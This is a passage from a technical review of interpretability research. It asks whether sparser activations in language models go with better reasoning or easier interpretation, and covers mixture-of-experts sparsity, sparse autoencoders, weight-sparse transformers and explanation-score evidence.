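The researchers tested the rule on three models with 64 responses to each problem. The table shows how many percentage points the selected responses gained or lost compared with the average response.

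| Test | Qwen3-4B, reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | +10.4 | +4.4 | +10.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | +0.4 | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | −3.3 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | −3.8 | +0.8 | −3.0 |
| MBPP (code) | −0.8 | −4.7 | −0.4 |

The mathematics results are encouraging, but the test has only 60 problems, so a 10-point gain is about six more correct answers. A majority vote among the 64 answers did slightly better than the neuron rule in all three models. The researchers suggest that the rule does worse on code because a program can be correct in many ways and may draw on a wider range of knowledge.

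The rule also worked on mathematics when they counted neurons over only the first 32 tokens, then let the model finish the selected response. With the Qwen3-4B reasoning model, this gave 80.0%, compared with an average of 74.6%. After 32 tokens, the model has done little of its reasoning, so the count can't reflect a long series of failed attempts.

On LiveCodeBench, the early version of the rule turned a loss of 3.8 points into a gain of 7.2. However, the same model's average accuracy on that benchmark was 61.9% in one set of results and 58.7% in the other. Because the baseline varies this much, differences of a few points are weak evidence either way.

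### Imposing sparsity on a model

All of these comparisons measure sparsity without controlling it. To find out whether sparsity affects reasoning, researchers have to impose it and measure the change in accuracy.

Szatkowski and colleagues set small activations to zero in trained models. Their tests show that many activations are dispensable, but not that removing them helps. To test whether sparsity itself improves reasoning, one could take a model that answers badly under a direct prompt, set more of its activations to zero until they are as sparse as under a CoT prompt, and see whether its answers improve.

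Another approach is to build sparsity into the design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of one. A small component called the router gives every expert a score for the current token. Only the k experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) FFNᵢ(x)

Here FFNᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert outside the top k. If a layer has E experts, its sparsity is

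1 − k/E

With 2 of 8 experts active, the sparsity is 75%, and with 2 of 256 it is 99.2%.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens of text each. The models had 8 to 256 experts per layer, with 2 to 16 active. The researchers tested them on two tasks that mainly require knowledge, TriviaQA and HellaSwag, and on two sets of maths word problems, GSM8K and GSM-Plus.

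With more experts but the same number active, the models became better at predicting text and at the knowledge tasks. Their performance on the maths problems improved only up to a point and then declined, even though text prediction was still getting better.

They also compared models with the same number of active parameters, and so roughly the same amount of computation per token. Sparser models always did better on the knowledge tasks. On the maths problems, they did better when the number of active parameters was small, but denser models did better when it was large. The same reversal appeared on two programming tests, for which the researchers trained separate models mostly on Python code.

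Nakamura and colleagues trained the models on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, and separately had them generate 128 answers to each problem and took the most common one. Both methods raised accuracy overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer.

These results show that more sparsity does not always mean better reasoning, but they don't establish that sparsity caused the decline, because adding experts also gives a model more parameters to train on the same text. The table illustrates this for models with 16 layers, a stream width of 1,024 and two active experts, counting only the parameters in experts.

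| Experts per layer | Sparsity | Active feed-forward units per layer | Parameters in experts | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 4,096 | 0.8 billion | 155 |
| 64 | 96.9% | 4,096 | 6.4 billion | 19 |
| 256 | 99.2% | 4,096 | 25.8 billion | 5 |

Accuracy on the maths problems peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that with too many experts, each one is trained on too little text to learn to reason well, while the extra parameters remain useful for storing facts. They expect that more training text could make a sparser design best for reasoning. The decline may therefore be due more to a shortage of data than to inactive experts.

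Among models with the same training loss, or the same number of training tokens per parameter, those with more active experts also did better on the maths problems. Using more experts per token increases computation as well as reducing sparsity, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects either.

Expert sparsity also differs from the sparsity that Chen and colleagues measured. The designer fixes k and E in advance, so the proportion of active experts is the same for an easy question, a hard question and a CoT prompt. In the table above, sparsity rises from 75% to 99.2% with no change in the number of active units. Any effect of a prompt would have to appear in which experts the router selects, in the activations inside them, or in the residual stream. Jin and colleagues studied only dense models, which have a single feed-forward network per layer. They leave open whether harder inputs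 also produce sparser final states in mixture-of-experts models, where some of the effect might appear in the router's choice of experts instead.

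## Whether sparser activations are easier to interpret

Chen and colleagues rely on a common association in the field when they treat sparser activations as more interpretable. The reasoning starts with the fact that a person can list a few active units more easily than thousands. The list is informative if each unit has a single meaning, and a description of that meaning is correct if it predicts when the unit is active. The unit must also contribute to the model's behaviour, or the description explains nothing about the output.

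Being easy to describe and affecting the model's answer are separate properties. A latent that responds only to colons has one clear meaning, and its description would predict its activity perfectly, but it may have no effect on the answer to a maths problem. A neuron with a large effect on the answer may respond to so many things that no short description fits.

### Short lists and the connections between units

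A drop in activity helps a reader only if it leaves few enough neurons to examine. Llama 3.1 70B still had about 790,000 active feed-forward neurons per token under a CoT prompt. Examining them at one minute each would take 18 months without a break, only three weeks less than under the standard prompt.

Even a short list of units can be hard to interpret if the units have many connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes two circuits in models trained on Python code. One closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Its two feed-forward neurons and two channels of an attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit needs 9. The other circuit counts how deeply a list is nested. Its six channels have 283 connections, and components left out of the simplified circuit add another 1,217. The researchers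 think someone could trace the first circuit without knowing the task in advance, but that this would be difficult for the second. The two circuits have a similar number of main units, so the difference in difficulty comes mostly from the connections.

### Sparsity imposed during training

The same study offers some of the best evidence that sparsity can help. The researchers kept only about one in 1,000 weights nonzero in their sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could while it still performed the task well. What remained was the circuit for that task. Circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same error on ordinary text. Each circuit preserved performance on its own, and deleting it while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

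The researchers also used the nesting circuit to predict mistakes. One residual-stream coordinate in this circuit holds the depth of the list, with larger values for deeper nesting. The model computes this value by averaging over the preceding tokens, so a very long list should dilute it and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The coordinate is easy to interpret, but it represents depth by the size of its value, which a count of active coordinates doesn't measure.

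These models have sparse weights, so the results don't isolate the effect of sparse activations. Sparser weights also made the residual stream sparser, as measured by kurtosis. In addition, the researchers kept only about one in four activations nonzero in the neurons and in the channels that read from and write to the stream. But weight sparsity let them keep more activations nonzero before features became polysemantic. A model with more active units can therefore be easier to interpret if those units have fewer connections.

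Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested activation sparsity more directly. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only a fixed number of feed-forward neurons to be active in each layer:

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

In the main model, TopK keeps the 8 largest of each layer's 8,192 activations, so about 0.1% of the neurons are active at any token.

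GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons based on the texts that activated the neuron most. Using only that description, it then judged whether the neuron was active in 20 new texts, half of which activated it. Interpretability was measured by the accuracy of these judgments, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
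| Dense, same prediction error as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, 8 active per layer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The dense model with the same number of neurons scored far lower, so width explains little of the gain. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

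Some neurons also had effects that matched their descriptions. The model completed "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" at a probability of 0.98, and a circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95% of that probability on its own. Forcing one neuron that tracks hunger to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons worked equally well, with a median size of 12.

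This is strong evidence for the link in a small model with a simple vocabulary. But it concerns sparsity during training, which influences what each neuron learns to represent, whereas a CoT prompt comes after the weights are fixed. If a neuron responds to both Python code and romance novels, making most other neurons inactive does not remove either meaning. The prompt may rule out one meaning in a particular context, but any informative text might do the same.

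How a model becomes sparse matters even during training. Korznikov and colleagues discuss an earlier activation function, the softmax linear unit, which lowers average neuron activity without strictly limiting it. They note that lower activity can hide a neuron's extra meanings instead of removing them. A prompt that pushes weak activations towards zero could do the same.

Sparse training also has drawbacks. Korznikov and colleagues' models had to be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same prediction error with 8 active neurons as with 64. Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and some of their units still have several meanings, especially in circuits for more complex tasks.

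### Sparse codes that mix or hide features

An SAE lets researchers study an existing dense model through a sparse code, but a sparser code does not always have clearer latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when the average number of active latents, L0, does not match the number of features present. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes features that tend to occur together. If it is too high, the SAE finds other solutions that also mix features. They conclude that L0 is too low in most commonly used SAEs.

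A small example shows why mixing features can help. Suppose features A and B have directions at right angles and strength 1. They occur together in half of the inputs and separately in the other half. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. It can give each feature its own latent, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or tilt the two latents towards each other, to (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, 0.85).

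| Input | Share of inputs | Error with separate latents | Error with mixed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 25% | 0 | 0.28 |
| B only | 25% | 0 | 0.28 |
| A and B | 50% | 1 | 0.11 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Training favours the mixed latents because their average error is lower, although neither corresponds to a single feature. Separate latents, one for each feature, would reconstruct every input perfectly if the SAE could use both on inputs that contain both features.

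In toy models with known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method for choosing L0 found the correct value. In language models, it picked values at which probes using only a few latents worked best. A researcher who keeps lowering L0 to get shorter lists of active latents may therefore end up with less meaningful latents.

A sparsity penalty can also cause feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a more general one. For example, one feature might represent words that begin with S and another the word "short", again at right angles and with strength 1. If each has its own latent, the code for "short" has two active entries and an L1 norm of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector with a value of 1.41, which is sparser and has a lower penalty. An SAE with separate encoder weights can then learn to keep the general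 latent inactive on "short". Interpreting that latent as "words beginning with S" would be right for most words but wrong for "short", with no visible reason for the exception.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs recover a model's own units. They could do this because each active neuron in their sparse model adds a known vector to the layer's output. They trained an SAE on those outputs with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. On average, the closest SAE direction to each neuron's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Even with the right sparsity, an SAE trained only on a layer's outputs can learn directions quite different from the ones the layer uses.

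### What the Pythia explanation scores show

Chen and colleagues measured how well descriptions fit their latents with an explanation score. For each latent, GPT-3.5-turbo read the text snippets that activated it most and wrote a description. In the next step, a language model used the description to predict the latent's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations aᵢ and the predicted ones pᵢ:

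r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose a latent has activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0 on four tokens. The prediction 0, 0, 10, 0 scores 1, because correlation ignores scale. The prediction 0, 10, 0, 0 picks the wrong token and scores −0.33. A useless description would score about 0 on average.

The researchers scored 50 latents for each model and prompt, using the SAEs with a dictionary ratio of 4.

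| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, CoT | 0.018 | 0.056 |
| Average score, direct | 0.016 | −0.013 |
| Standard deviation, CoT | 0.125 | 0.147 |
| Standard deviation, direct | 0.116 | 0.071 |
| t | 0.082 | 2.96 |
| p | 0.935 | 0.004 |

In the larger model, the difference of 0.069 between the two prompts is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.12. But the average correlation under the reasoning prompt is only 0.056, which accounts for about 0.3% (0.056²) of the variation in a latent's activity. The average under the direct prompt is slightly below zero and indistinguishable from chance. The descriptions therefore leave almost all of a typical latent's activity unexplained under either prompt.

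A few latents may account for much of the difference. Chen and colleagues report that some CoT latents scored around 0.6, which corresponds to 36% of the variation. If three of the 50 had that score, the average of the other 47 would be only 0.021. The CoT dictionary might then contain a few well-described latents, without CoT latents being easier to describe in general. Checking this would require the individual scores.

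The smaller model's results do not fit well with a link between sparsity and interpretability. Its activations also became sparser under the CoT prompt, but the explanation scores hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that CoT may slightly hinder interpretability in this model, because the median score was higher under the direct prompt. However, the p-value of 0.935 provides no support for a difference in average scores in either direction. The data are still compatible with differences of up to about 0.05, so the prompts may not be equivalent.

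The low scores may partly reflect how the researchers trained the SAEs. If the SAEs learned only from the final token of each prompt, scoring them on every token of a snippet would test them on many vectors unlike their training data. The t-test also doesn't account for variation between separately trained SAEs.

Scores also depend on the text used for scoring. Cunningham and colleagues found significantly lower scores when they tested descriptions only on random text fragments, without the fragments that activated each latent most. Their SAE latents still scored higher than those from the other methods they tried, especially in early layers. They also point out that sparser latents are active in fewer random fragments, which probably lowers their scores. A comparison of sparse and dense latents can therefore depend on the scoring procedure as well as on how meaningful the latents are.

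Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are indirect and that they did not test the descriptions by changing the model. A description can predict when a latent is active without showing what the latent does.

### Good descriptions of untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether high explanation scores require a model to have learned anything. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they used the same models before training and after replacing the trained weights with random numbers of similar size.

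They scored 100 latents from each SAE with fuzzing, a test that takes less compute. A language model is given a latent's description and texts with certain tokens marked, then predicts whether the marked tokens activate the latent. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. The gap was wider in Pythia-70M and narrower in the largest model. Scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test can detect latents without consistent meaning.

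Random networks can have describable latents because the same token always starts from the same vector. Suppose the token vectors are already sparse sums of feature directions, x = Dz, where z holds the strengths of the features. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the strengths in z do not, so the output is exactly as sparse as the input. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that the nonlinearity can make activations even sparser. A sparse code with clear descriptions may therefore reflect the structure of the text rather than a computation the model learned.

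The latents in trained and random models do differ in kind. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, one latent responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is zero if the latent is active on only one token. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, while in random ones it stayed mostly low. Some latents in the trained model were active on many different tokens and still had good descriptions. The researchers claim only that average scores cannot prove that SAEs find what trained models learn, not that SAEs miss it.

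Chen and colleagues compared CoT latents with direct-prompt latents but not with latents from a version of the model with random weights. The second comparison would help explain the higher scores in Pythia-2.8B. If the random version also had higher scores under the CoT prompt, the repeated examples in the prompt would be a better explanation than any change in how the trained model reasons.

### Describing single weights by their effects

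Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, combined a test of description with a test of effect. They set a single feed-forward weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program as a rule for when the weight matters. The rule might, for example, select tokens that follow a quotation mark.

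To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and then did the reverse. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the prediction error from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.02, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the error to 2.09, those tokens recover 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.80. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

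The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The stricter test required a rule to hold reliably across ten new sections of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | Ten new sections |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models clearly did better, but most of their nonzero weights still had no reliable short description. For Pythia-70M, only about one in 30 of the apparent successes on the original text held up, which shows that testing on that text can be very misleading.

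Part of the gap may come from effect size. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes its predictions very little, which makes any rule hard to verify. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects had reliable descriptions, while the Pythia-70M sample contained none with effects that large. Dense models may spread their computation over so many weights that single weights are the wrong units to describe.

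### Latents that respond to the vocabulary of reasoning

A latent's description can also predict its activity on reasoning text but misidentify what the latent responds to. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines latents that are much more active on reasoning text than on other text. These latents could represent a step of logic or just words such as "wait" and "therefore".

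Like *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, they argue that a sparsity penalty favours such cues. Their theorem shows how strongly this depends on the number of directions involved. Suppose the varied part of reasoning has total strength b and is spread randomly over m directions at right angles. With a penalty of λ, the share of its energy that remains in the code is on average at most

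√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

With λ = 0.4 and b = 1, the limit is about 5% for 100 directions and less than 0.01% for 400. A verbal cue with the same total strength but only one direction would keep a value of 0.8. The theorem assumes a dictionary that already contains all the right directions, so it does not account for failures in SAE training.

To test real latents, the researchers selected the 100 that differed most between text with and without reasoning in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the words that activated each latent most and inserted a few of them into text without reasoning. This was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

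The researchers called a latent token-driven if its average rose by at least 0.8 of its standard deviation on text without reasoning. A latent with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would qualify if its average reached 0.5, even if reasoning text raised it to 5. Some of these latents may therefore respond to words and, more strongly, to something else in reasoning text.

For latents that did not respond to inserted words, a language model looked for counterexamples by writing non-reasoning text that activated the latent and rephrasing reasoning text so that it kept its meaning but no longer activated the latent. No latent passed all the tests. In a small additional experiment, artificially increasing the activation of some of these latents hardly changed the models' results on the chosen benchmarks.

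These tests are strict because a latent has to respond to reasoning in any wording and to nothing else. A model could still represent reasoning internally if its latents failed them. By the researchers' own theorem, the relevant signals could be spread over many directions, none of which would pass as a reasoning feature by itself. A latent that mainly detects words may also influence the answer, as with the single latent that led Llama 3.1 8B to write out its working. The tests do show that a label such as "multi-step calculation" needs more support than a difference in activation between CoT and direct prompts.

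### Whether the answer depends on shared latents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether latents that are active during CoT also support the answer a model gives without it. They studied five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, including GSM8K. They compared a run in which the model answered directly with one in which it wrote out its reasoning first. In both runs they recorded the residual stream at the position of the answer, so unlike Chen and colleagues, they measured activations after the reasoning was complete.

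They also used one SAE for both runs at each layer, so a given latent has the same meaning in each. They identified the latents active in both runs and subtracted their contribution from the direct run:

x′ = x − D(h ⊙ m)

Here h is the code for x, and m is 1 for shared latents and 0 for all others. Subtracting only this part avoids the reconstruction error that may have affected the Pythia patches. They then measured the effect as the drop in the probability of the model's answer, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.3 would be an effect of 0.5.

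Removing the shared latents lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other active latents had almost no effect. This difference held when the researchers matched the overall size of the change. Also removing latents that were active only in the direct run made little further difference. In the cases they studied, the direct answer therefore depended on latents that were also active after CoT.

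This does not mean that the latents represent steps of reasoning. Removing the same number of the strongest latents had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones. Strong latents may be more likely to be active in both runs, in which case the shared set would consist largely of them. The test also included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without CoT. This makes the two runs easier to compare but leaves out the questions on which reasoning changed the answer.

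The overlap between the two runs was a poor guide to the effect of the shared latents. Among examples with above-median similarity between the codes, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Of the three similarity measures, the one that counts shared latents and ignores their strength was the weakest. Counting active latents therefore reveals little about which of them matter to the answer.

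Making the code sparser did not change this much. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared an SAE with about 105 active latents per token with one that had about 46. Mostly the same examples had large effects with both SAEs, with a correlation above 0.8. The sparser SAE left fewer than half as many latents to read, but the effects were no clearer, and in some middle and late layers they were slightly smaller.

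Descriptions of the shared latents were also less informative than hoped. For a logic question about Chinese folk art, they included transliterated Chinese names, academic terms about cultural heritage, and the style of examination questions. Some latents matched content in the written reasoning, but others in layers with large effects did not, so a person who read only the reasoning would have missed them.

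### Inspecting and removing localized and distributed features

The number of neurons that carry a feature affects how one can find and change it. Suppose a feature has strength 5 and each neuron normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. If one neuron carries the feature, its activation rises by five standard deviations, which is easy to see. If 100 neurons carry it equally, each rises by only half a standard deviation, and someone looking at the neurons one by one would probably miss it. But the weighted sum of all 100 along the feature's direction rises by 5, and its standard deviation is still 1, so the feature is as clear as in the first case.

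Removing the feature works in a similar way. One can set neurons to zero, or use the feature's direction w, with length 1, and subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · w)w

The table shows how much of the feature remains, assuming that nothing else is active.

| Change | Carried by one neuron | Spread equally over 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Set the top neuron to zero | 0% | 99% |
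| Set the top five neurons to zero | 0% | 95% |
| Subtract the direction | 0% | 0% |

Removing a neuron is a simple way to remove a localized feature and requires no extra training, but it also removes whatever the neuron contributes to other features. Korznikov and colleagues estimated how serious this can be by training a dense feed-forward layer to imitate their sparse one. Each neuron in the dense layer combined about 150 neurons from the sparse layer. Setting one dense neuron to zero could therefore disturb many unrelated features while only weakening the intended one.

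Subtracting a direction is more precise only if the direction is accurate. If a learned direction has a cosine similarity of c with the true one, subtracting it leaves 1 − c² of the feature's strength. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the average similarity was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder, which would leave 78% and about half of the feature's strength, respectively. An edit could therefore fail because the direction is inaccurate, even if the model uses the feature. After an edit, it is worth training a new probe on all the neurons to see whether the feature can still be detected, and checking that unrelated behaviour has not changed.

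In the residual stream, a direction is a better unit of analysis than individual neurons, even for a feature with a low neuron count, because the individual coordinates have no special role in the computation. In the feed-forward layer, it is reasonable to start with individual neurons, since some features depend mainly on one or a few of them.

The difference matters especially if Chen and colleagues are right that complex features involve more neurons under a CoT prompt. Someone who examined only the few strongly active neurons would then find mostly simple features, such as a punctuation mark or a particular word. Features that combine several parts of a problem would be spread over many weakly active neurons, and the sparser the activations looked, the easier it would be to dismiss those neurons as inactive.
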